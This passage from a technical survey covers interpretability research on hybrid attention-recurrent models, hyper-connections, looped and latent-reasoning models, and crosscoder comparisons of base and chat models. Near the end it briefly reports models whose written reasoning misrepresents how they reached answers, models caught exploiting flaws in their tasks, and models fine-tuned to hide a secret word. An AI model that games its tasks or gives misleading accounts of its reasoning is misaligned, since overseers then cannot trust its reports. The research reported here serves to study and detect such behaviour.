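Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight release when it appeared in July 2026. Its November successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69 recurrent layers but replaces the 24 attention layers with sparse attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The Falcon-H1 models instead run attention and a recurrent component side by side in every layer, and *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Zamba as reusing a single attention module at several depths. Some hybrids, including Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025), also use mixture-of-experts layers, so researchers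 have to account for the experts as well as the mix of attention and recurrence.

### Tools that transferred to recurrent models

In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV, two families of language models without softmax attention. All three worked to some extent:

- **Tuned lens.** This version of the logit lens applies a trained linear correction at each layer before decoding. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.
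- **Probes.** The group fine-tuned Mamba to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered correctly, could still recover the right answers from the "Bob" prompts.
- **Steering.** On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as a survival instinct, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in a transformer trained on the same text. It had almost no effect on some behaviours in either model.

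These methods use the residual stream, which both recurrent models and transformers have, so their success is not very surprising. The group also steered the recurrent state itself. They took the difference between the states produced by "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it once, just before the model's reply. When asked for a story about dogs, RWKV then wrote one in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every position while the model writes.

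Paulo and colleagues deliberately excluded models with softmax attention, so their results don't show how a hybrid model divides computation between attention and recurrent layers.

### Removing one kind of layer

Developers keep some attention in hybrids largely because recurrent layers are poor at exact recall, which suggests that attention might do all the retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested this in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, using two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma and another hybrid, Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid a short piece of information in irrelevant text and asked each model to find it as they ablated (switched off) more and more attention heads.

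With no attention, all three models scored 0% on retrieval, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with only about 15% of its attention heads, chosen for how sharply they focused on particular tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this reduced version lost 6 points, while the version with no attention lost about 42.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments show that retrieval needs attention, but they don't establish the researchers' stronger conclusion that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, because those layers were running in every test. If retrieval needed both kinds of layer, removing attention would still reduce the score to zero. Michalak and Abreu also note that switching off attention heads distorts the input to every later layer, and this damage could explain some of the failures.

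Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the 6 attention layers raised perplexity on ordinary text from 7.6 to 625, and removing the 18 recurrent layers raised it to about 268,000. The comparison is uneven because they removed three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. In a control experiment, they removed six randomly chosen layers in each of five trials. The one set that included the model's first layer, which is recurrent, gave a perplexity of about 204,000, while the other four averaged 350. Much of the damage from removing the recurrent layers could therefore come from the first layer alone.

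Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison because every layer has both an attention component and a recurrent one. Removing the recurrent components raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing the attention components raised it to only 17.7. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar division in Qwen3.5, where attention mattered more for answering questions about earlier text and recurrent layers for predicting text. These ablations show that recurrent layers are important for predicting text, but they don't show whether those layers help with retrieval.

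### Separating the two memories

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a context, then erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state, leaving the layers in place. Each model then processed a question normally.

The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a dictionary or list when they had only the KV cache, but scored zero when they had only the recurrent state. When the context told them to answer in a particular language, however, the state alone preserved 70–80% of their accuracy at following the instruction, and the cache alone preserved about 1%. After an instruction to answer only in French, a model with only the cache could name French as the required language but still replied in English to a greeting.

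Erasing one memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, so the group also combined memories from two ordinary runs. Each run had a context with its own dictionary and required language. The model received the cache from the first run and the state from the second. In at least 99% of cases, it gave the value from the first dictionary in the language required by the second context. This fits the French story about dogs, in which changing only the state changed the language.

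The state seems to retain something closer to a general impression than a record. With only the state available, the models wrongly identified "sleep" as part of a list of related words such as "pillow" and "dream".

These experiments test what each memory retains from the context, but not what the recurrent layers do with the question, because those layers processed the question normally throughout.

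### Recurrent layers build the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies this remaining step. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and the model has to give the value of one key. The intact models answered at least 99% of these questions correctly.

The group first cut Qwen3.5-9B short after each layer in turn. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer, and then rose sharply. The lookup therefore seems to start there. They then tested each *block*, their term for a run of consecutive recurrent layers, in two ways:

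- **Removal** sets the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every position.
- **Transplanting** uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. The researchers copy the block's output at the final token from one run into the other. If this output determines what the model looks up, the model should answer the other prompt's question.

The two tests gave opposite results for the two most important blocks. Removing the first block cut accuracy to 1%, but transplanting its output changed no answers. Removing the block just before layer 19, called the *Address block* by the group, left accuracy at 100%, but transplanting its output redirected 99% of answers. Transplanting the output of any other block had no effect.

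For retrieval, the first block only has to preserve which word each token is, and it doesn't need any memory of earlier words. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear function applied to each token separately, accuracy stayed at 1.00. The block does more for ordinary text, where the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

The Address block controls where layer 19 attends, mainly by supplying the query. The group found this by recomputing the layer's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The layer still gave most attention to the right entry in every prompt when the keys were replaced, but in only about half of the prompts when the query was replaced.

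The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying in the other run's state just before the final token also redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the final token redirected none. By then, the block had already processed the question, and its state contained the key to look up.

### When later layers compensate

Testing by removal failed to identify the Address block because the model had backups. Without the block, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative fell by about half. But two later attention layers still found the entry, using a weaker signal from other recurrent blocks.

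An ablation measures how well a model performs without a component. Later layers may compensate for the loss, so the result can be very different from what the component does when it is present. Ablation would have been enough to identify the block in models with less redundancy, since removing it cut accuracy on the same task to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the smallest Granite model tested. Zeng and colleagues did not test RecurrentGemma or Jamba, but their results show that recurrent layers contribute to retrieval in at least some hybrids.

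Testing components one at a time can also miss an effect. Transplanting any one of the three layers in Qwen3.5-9B's Address block changed no answers, but transplanting all three together redirected nearly all of them.

### Swapping blocks between model families

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 come from different companies and use different recurrent layers, but Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block in one family with the other's. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' residual streams and left the models' own weights unchanged.

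| Block from → model that received it | Accuracy with block removed | With a linear map only | With the donor's recurrent outputs zeroed | With the donor's full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

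The controls were needed because a flexible enough translation could have solved the task by itself. Neither the translation nor the donor's feed-forward layers solved it alone, so the recurrent computation must have supplied most of the improvement.

The last swap was much less successful. The group removed the layers after layer 19 of Qwen3.5-9B so that they could not compensate. This lowered the model's normal accuracy to 0.75, and the swap recovered only a small part of that. Granite 4.0 7B does the job in two blocks separated by an attention layer, and the swap left out that layer.

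This result is encouraging for interpretability. Two model families whose designs look different seem to have learned nearly interchangeable ways of doing this one job, so an explanation of one hybrid may partly apply to another. It is too early to expect the same of more complicated behaviour.

### The circuit spreads out in larger models

The group repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. Each result below is an average over three wordings of the prompt, which is why the figure for removal in the 9B model is slightly lower than 1.00.

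| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, one block guides three attention layers because the first layer influences the other two. In the two larger models, different blocks guide different attention layers, and no single block can redirect the answer. A researcher who tested the 27B model one block at a time could easily conclude that no block affected what it retrieved. But redundancy doesn't simply increase with size. The 35B-A3B model depended on its Address blocks far more than the 27B model did, and Zeng and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

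### Questions that need two lookups

Two months before this work appeared, Kale and colleagues had studied questions that require two lookups. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice's name and then use it as the key for a second lookup. They wanted to find where in the network the model uses the key to retrieve the answer.

Their *crossed test* copies the residual stream at the final token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice is in the office, and this fact is in row 14 of the list. In the second, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall, with Bob's fact in row 14. The copied vector could carry three different things, each of which favours a different place:

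| What the copied vector carries | Place that should gain |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key, Alice | Garden |
| The position of the fact, row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall, used for comparison |

The strength of the key is then

key effect = (change in the score for "garden") − (change in the score for "hall")

Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any effect that raises or lowers all the places together.

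Kale and colleagues ran this test at every layer of twelve models: five hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, two Falcon-H1 models that run them in parallel, and five dense transformers. In every model, the key effect peaked just before a layer with attention. Across that layer, the key effect fell and the effect of the finished answer rose. This pattern is informative only for the five alternating hybrids, since the other models have attention in every layer. In Nemotron-H-8B, one of those hybrids, attention layers accounted for 95% of the total rise in the finished answer's effect, although they are only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens.

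The recurrent layers helped carry the key to that point. In Nemotron-H, the group replaced the outputs of three recurrent layers with those from a story where the key was Bob. Only 10% of the lookup for Alice remained, compared with 72% when they replaced the outputs of three other nearby recurrent layers. Like Zeng's group, they found that attention performs most of the lookup and that recurrent layers help supply the key.

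Probes can detect information that no longer affects a model's output. After the attention layer had used the key, a probe could still recover it in 62–86% of the stories, against 33% by chance. But in the three hybrids with no attention layers left after that point, the key no longer pushed the model towards the matching place.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Kale and colleagues studied hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. To test whether these layers can look up facts by themselves, they replaced the layers' states while the model answered a question about Alice. In one run, the new states came from a story that placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen. In the other, they came from the same story with the two places swapped. Everything else in the model stayed the same.

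In four of the seven hybrids tested, the exchange moved the answer towards the kitchen, multiplying the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H-8B, where it appeared in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places that the question did not depend on changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06. The layers therefore seem to look up the particular person the question asks about.

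The effect rarely changes the model's first choice, because attention has usually put the original answer well ahead. For example, a lead of 4 points in score means odds of about 55 to 1, and a factor of 2.7 would only reduce them to about 20 to 1. Experiments that measure only accuracy would miss this effect, which may partly explain why the studies by Michalak and Abreu and by Afendulev and colleagues found no retrieval from the recurrent state. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, exchanging the states changed the first choice to the state's answer in an additional 22% of the 200 Nemotron-H stories, but only an additional 1–11% in the other three models.

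Researchers also cannot tell from a model's design whether it will retrieve information from its recurrent state. RecurrentGemma-9B did not, as one might expect, because its state does not store values under keys. But two NVIDIA models with Mamba-2 layers, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron Nano 12B v2, did not either. NVIDIA made Nemotron Nano 9B v2 by shrinking the 12B model, yet the smaller model does retrieve from its recurrent state. Nemotron-H-8B showed the effect for places but not for numbers.

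### How far the synthetic tasks generalise

Zeng's group used lists of eight pairs, and Kale's used generated lists of 17 facts. Such tasks isolate retrieval from other abilities and make it easy to write two prompts whose tokens line up, which transplants require. In an ordinary document, the relevant person may appear many times under different descriptions, and the question may not use any of the same words. Kale and colleagues describe natural text as an untested extension.

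These models also do more than retrieval. The perplexity results suggest that recurrent layers account for much of the models' ability to predict ordinary text, but none of these studies traced how the layers do it.

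## Multiple residual streams, loops and reasoning that is not written out

Hybrid models still have a single residual stream, and each token passes through every layer once. By contrast, hyper-connections split the stream into several, looped models run the same layers repeatedly, and latent reasoning models work through a problem in vectors instead of written words.

### How hyper-connections work

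A model with hyper-connections keeps several residual streams at each token position, four in the models below. Each block uses three learned maps:

- The **read map** r combines the streams into one vector, which becomes the block's input.
- The **write map** w sets how much of the block's output goes into each stream.
- The **mixer** M blends the streams with one another as they pass the block.

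If X holds the streams, one per row, and F is the block's computation, then

X′ = M · X + w · F(r · X)

The maps vary from token to token. An unrestricted mixing matrix M can amplify a signal at every block, which makes training unstable. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring M to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Mixing then redistributes what the streams hold without adding to it.

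According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses mHC throughout its V4 series. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two related designs, Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but no mixing between them, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four branches with a different kind of gate.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, attention contributed 2 points to a word's score. Suppose the model has two streams, A and B, and attention writes 2 units to A and none to B. A later mixer keeps 70% of each stream and moves 30% to the other, which leaves 1.4 units in A and 0.6 in B. A tool that reads only A would then understate attention's contribution by 30%. After a second identical mix, A holds 1.16 units and B holds 0.84.

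The arithmetic can be repaired. The maps blend whole streams but don't change the directions inside them, so they only multiply the ordinary virtual weight between two blocks by a single number:

link = (r · M · w) × virtual weight

The vector w belongs to the earlier block, r belongs to the later one, and M is the product of the mixers between them. In the example, w is (1,0). After one mix, the multiplier is 0.7 if the later block reads only A, and 0.5 if it reads both streams with a weight of 0.5 each. A researcher has to record the maps on each prompt and hold them fixed, as researchers do with attention weights in attribution graphs. The graph then doesn't show why the maps took those values.

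### Removing and restoring streams

This repair shows how to add up contributions across streams, but not whether the streams do different jobs. To study this, Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026) trained and released the first open mHC language model, which has 781 million parameters and four streams.

The group first ran the model normally and stored its streams and mixing maps. They then set two streams to zero at one layer, with the maps frozen, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Finally, they restored one of the two streams from the stored run:

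recovery = 1 − (change with one stream restored) / (change with both removed)

If removing both streams changes the predictions by 2, and restoring one reduces the change to 0.5, recovery is 75%. The results below are averages over layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
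| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one makes up for most of the loss of both. With streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovers 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Stream 1 recovers less than its partner in every pair, so high recovery doesn't always indicate redundancy. For example, restoring stream 0 while stream 1 is still missing recovers 84%, but this may only mean that the model depends little on stream 1.

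Some streams had similar activations but quite unequal effects, so comparing activations would not have revealed these differences. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to check logit-lens readings with stream ablations.

The model was also weak. It passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the group measured general changes in its predictions rather than whether it recalled a fact. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a capable model divides knowledge between streams.

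### One dominant stream or several

If one stream handled nearly all the computation, researchers could apply their existing tools to it and ignore the rest. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that this was roughly the case in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. The streams start as identical copies, and they suggest that a small early advantage then grows, because a stream that receives more of the blocks' output becomes larger and contributes more to later blocks.

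They trained crosscoders that reconstruct all four streams from one shared set of features, and assigned each feature to the stream in which its direction was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to a single stream. Blocks also mostly read from and wrote to this stream. Its activations were much larger than the others', which may have inflated its share of the features. But the mixers also mattered little. When they trained models with most mixers switched off, perplexity fell from 26.2 to 25.9 in the smaller model and stayed at 24.5 in the larger one.

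DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, is different. Zhao and colleagues measured how many streams each block effectively uses:

effective streams = 1 / Σ p²

where p is each stream's share of the read or write weight. Shares of 70% and 30% give 1 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 1.7 streams. The average in DeepSeek was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the dominant stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at 32 of 44 places in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of 42 in the second half. At 38% of all places, the main stream for reading was not the main one for writing. A tool that followed only one stream would soon lose track of the computation.

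The group then simplified the maps in the running model, without retraining it:

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Each mixer in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest read or write weights kept | 2.4% or 2.7% |
| Only the two largest read or write weights kept | 12.1% or 14.0% |

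Even the less-used streams affect the model's performance. Keeping only the two largest write weights cut its score on school mathematics from 96% to 58%, although blocks write to fewer than two streams on average by the measure above.

The mixer results are good news for interpretability because researchers could probably use one fixed set of mixers for the early layers and ignore mixing in the later ones. They would then need to record only the read and write maps for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured weights and similarities but did not extract features, so it is still unknown what each stream contains.

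### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped model sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds computation without adding parameters. Huginn-3.5B, an open model, has two blocks at the start, four in the middle that repeat and two at the end. If the middle blocks run 16 times, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks, with only eight distinct sets of weights.

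In a looped model, the same weights can do different work on each pass because they receive different vectors. A transcoder trained on the first pass may therefore be inaccurate on the tenth, and ablating a layer in the usual way removes it from every pass. Text diffusion models also reuse their layers, but they produce tokens between steps. A looped model passes only vectors from one pass to the next, so its intermediate steps do not have to be expressed in words.

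Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in Huginn. A model that works out 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, for example, should represent 6 before 7. The researchers told Huginn to answer immediately and decoded its vectors after each pass. On 67 problems that Huginn solved, the intermediate result and the final answer both became more prominent in the first few passes, with no clear delay between them. In most examples their order reversed at around the sixth pass, which the researchers could not explain.

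The reading also depended heavily on the decoder. After the last of the four repeated blocks, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When the group passed the same vector through the model's two final blocks before decoding it, they got a list of digits. After the first repeated block, only the logit lens returned digits.

### Loops that settle down

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for these jumps. The researchers compared Huginn with Ouro, Parcae and a Llama model that its developers had converted to use loops. They ran each model for up to 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems.

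In three of the four, the vectors soon reached a *fixed point*, where another pass changes almost nothing. A simplified loop with a single number shows how this can happen:

x′ = a · x + 3

If a is 0.5 and x starts at 0, the values are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they approach 6. If a is 1, the values are 3, 6 and 9, and they keep growing. The 3 stands for the original input, which Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama feed in again on every pass. Ouro doesn't feed the input in again, and it kept drifting.

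Each layer settles at its own fixed point, so the vector keeps repeating the same cycle. In Huginn, the vector after the fourth repeated block is at a different point in the cycle from the vector after the first, so there is no reason to expect one decoder to work for both. The two studies are consistent on this point.

Blayney and colleagues also measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. When the models ran no more passes than in training, each layer behaved similarly from one pass to the next. In three of the models, a single pass went through much the same stages as a comparable ordinary transformer, though for the converted Llama the match was with that transformer's middle layers. Huginn again differed, and its stages matched no ordinary model the group knew of.

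An explanation of a layer on one pass may therefore apply to later passes too, at least once the vectors have settled. The evidence for this is fairly coarse, since two layers can spread their attention equally widely while moving different information. The explanation also may not hold beyond the number of passes used in training, because Ouro's layers behaved differently when the group ran it for longer than that. The group also set a directly in small test models trained on at most 16 passes. With a at 0.25, a model behaved consistently up to 128 passes, but with a at 1, its behaviour drifted and its perplexity rose.

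It is less clear whether loops carry out separate steps of reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. With written reasoning, it reached at least 24.9%. Blayney and colleagues found that probes on Huginn's vectors improved only for about the first ten passes. Both results suggest that the loop mostly refines an answer. But Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, and Blayney and colleagues did not look for intermediate results, so both groups could have missed step-by-step reasoning.

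### A loop that does work in steps

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) found such steps in much smaller models. Each prompt listed the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order. The model had to start at one node, follow the links for a given number of hops and name the node it reached. Every intermediate node is known, so the researchers could train a probe for each hop.

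A model with four layers and eight passes advanced about one hop per pass, while a model with four passes advanced several. The researchers then replaced the model's working vectors with those from a prompt that had the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, doing this after the second pass made the model finish the other prompt's walk every time. In the third run, this happened every time only when they replaced the vectors after the sixth pass.

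This supports the idea that the loop uses the vectors the probes read. But in a harder test, where the vectors came from a prompt with a different ring, the model continued from the copied node along its own ring in only one of five runs. The vectors probably contain more than the current node, or store it in a form that depends on the ring.

The researchers suggest that the decoder and Huginn's training may explain why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. In the small models, probes detected the hops in most runs, but the logit lens tracked every hop in only one run for each number of passes. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training, while each small model always used the same number, which allowed it to spread the hops evenly. The small models were also trained on walks of every length, and ordinary text is not that regular.

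Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a 30-million-parameter looped model trained on invented facts. Answers that required more facts took more passes, but the intermediate facts never appeared among the words decoded by the logit lens. The correct answer then took a large lead within a single pass. Lam-Muir looked for the intermediate facts only through the output vocabulary, so a trained probe might still have found them.

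A looped model can be easier to read than an ordinary one. Sesodia and colleagues also trained an ordinary 32-layer model on the ring task, which it could learn only at a lower learning rate or with extra training signals in its middle layers. At the lower rate, almost none of the hops became readable before layer 25, and then they all appeared within a few layers. The looped model, with an eighth of the parameters, was much easier to follow.

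### Reasoning in vectors

Many language models write out their reasoning, a practice called *chain of thought*, before they answer. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of this text with vectors. Normally a model turns its final vector into a word and takes that word as its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the word and feeds the vector back directly:

next input = g(final vector)

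Two such designs are Coconut, where g leaves the vector unchanged, and CODI, where g is a small network. After a set number of these *latent vectors*, the model returns to text and answers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both designs on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent vectors each. They first tested whether the models needed the vectors by cutting the reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent vectors. They then trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training. On the puzzles, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 percentage points of direct answers. Its apparent advantage in earlier work therefore came mainly from how the models were trained.

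On school arithmetic, by contrast, the models did need their latent vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to list the ten most likely words for each vector, then searched the lists for the steps of a correct solution. One problem was to find how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's vectors decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

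Across the four combinations of design and model, the researchers found a complete solution in 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. They found solutions taken from other problems in only 2–8%, even when they counted the best of five. The search could fill gaps with numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to 8–17% for the other three combinations, which mostly stored results but not the numbers used to calculate them.

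Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. They guess a step from the decoded numbers, change one number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, this verified a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when one of three checks per step had to succeed, and in 67% when all three had to. They say that neither method proves the model uses the steps. Both model designs also learned from written solutions, so a model that developed latent reasoning without them might be much harder to decode.

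### Readable patterns in models without latent reasoning

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested how much such readings prove. They built a control that is trained like Coconut but uses fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. The control's decoded words matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, so readable steps can appear without feeding vectors back.

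The group also removed the latent vectors, or the control's tokens, from models based on GPT-2:

| Model | Logic puzzles: intact → removed | Arithmetic: intact → removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages partly shuffled | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

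These results match Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that latent vectors matter for arithmetic and hardly at all for the puzzles. The disagreement is about what the decoded words show. The control's results show that readable steps are not evidence for a mechanism special to latent reasoning. The words could still be meaningful, because a model could also calculate intermediate results at the control's fixed tokens. Aswal and colleagues looked for individual results, so it is unknown how often their control would pass the stricter search for a complete solution.

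Removal tests have limits here too, as they did with the backups in hybrid models. On the puzzles, removing Coconut's vectors changed almost nothing, but strongly amplifying certain directions in them changed many answers, so the vectors could still influence the model even though its answers barely depended on them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Ordinary models can also solve problems without writing out the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a standard Llama-3.2-1B to answer immediately, and it scored 99.8% on puzzles that nominally take six steps, though it may have found a shortcut. On arithmetic, it scored 30%, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 59%.

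When a model does write out its reasoning, the text can misrepresent how it reached the answer. Aswal and colleagues cite studies in which written steps, including the model's apparent checks of its own work, had little effect on the final answer. Still, Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the text has helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their tasks.

How much a model depends on its written steps also varies with its training. Models trained to write out their reasoning needed 47–98% of it before their answers stopped changing, on the same logic puzzles that other models answered directly.

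## Fine-tuned and domain-specific models

Models with the same design can still differ in their training. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It can produce many models from one base model, for example by turning the base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant, and then the assistant into a medical specialist. A dictionary of features built for the original model may not fit the fine-tuned one. Developers also use language-model designs for proteins, DNA or robot movements, and nobody may know what the features of a protein or DNA model mean.

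### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number and size of a model's layers unchanged, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model also runs on its fine-tuned variants. In 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that base-model SAEs did about as well as purpose-built ones on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not on Gemma v1 2B. A follow-up, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, concluded that the result depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. Most, but not all, of the SAEs for the diffusion model Dream still worked after instruction tuning.

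Even a very accurate reconstruction can miss what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a base model uses only two of three dimensions, and its SAE has learned directions only for those two. Fine-tuning then moves an activation from (3,4,0) to (3,4,0.5). The SAE still returns (3,4,0), which omits the change even though it captures 99% of the activation's squared length.

The loss can also be concentrated in the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. The tool was applied to variants of four models, each trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of variance that the tool explained fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the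 game, so a check on ordinary text would have greatly understated the problem. For the smaller models, the share fell little or rose. But the tool was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens.

Compressing a model can have a similar effect. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B to versions with half the weights removed. Unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with one pruning method, and to 7.7% with a simpler one that removes the smallest weights.

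### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

Researchers can also study the change that fine-tuning makes to a model, an approach called *model diffing*. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so the change may be easier to understand than the whole model.

In a crosscoder's shared dictionary, each feature j has a single activation f for a given text, but a separate direction for each model:

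base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ · (1 + (chat length − base length) / (larger of the two lengths))

A score of 1 suggests that the feature exists only in the chat model, 0 that it exists only in the base model, and about 0.5 that the two models share it. For example, lengths of 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model give a score of 0.75.

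Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this score can be badly misleading. The standard crosscoder keeps few features active by adding a penalty to its training loss:

penalty = Σ fⱼ · (base length + chat length)

This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways. One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model. For each model, training minimises (c − d)² + d, where c is the real contribution and d is the learned length. The best length is c − 0.5, which is 0.5 for the chat model. For the base model it would be −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so it becomes zero and the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

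The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder learns the same concept twice, once for each model. The penalty adds the two lengths, so two features incur exactly the same penalty as one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they took each feature that seemed unique to the chat model and calculated the amount of it that best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's amount to the chat model's should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. The feature in the example would score 0.4, although its learned length in the base model is zero. Separate versions of this test show whether the crosscoder missed the feature in the base model or represented it with other features.

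The group compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The group then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and does not penalise length. Most of the features it marked as unique passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal.

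### How much of the change a crosscoder captures

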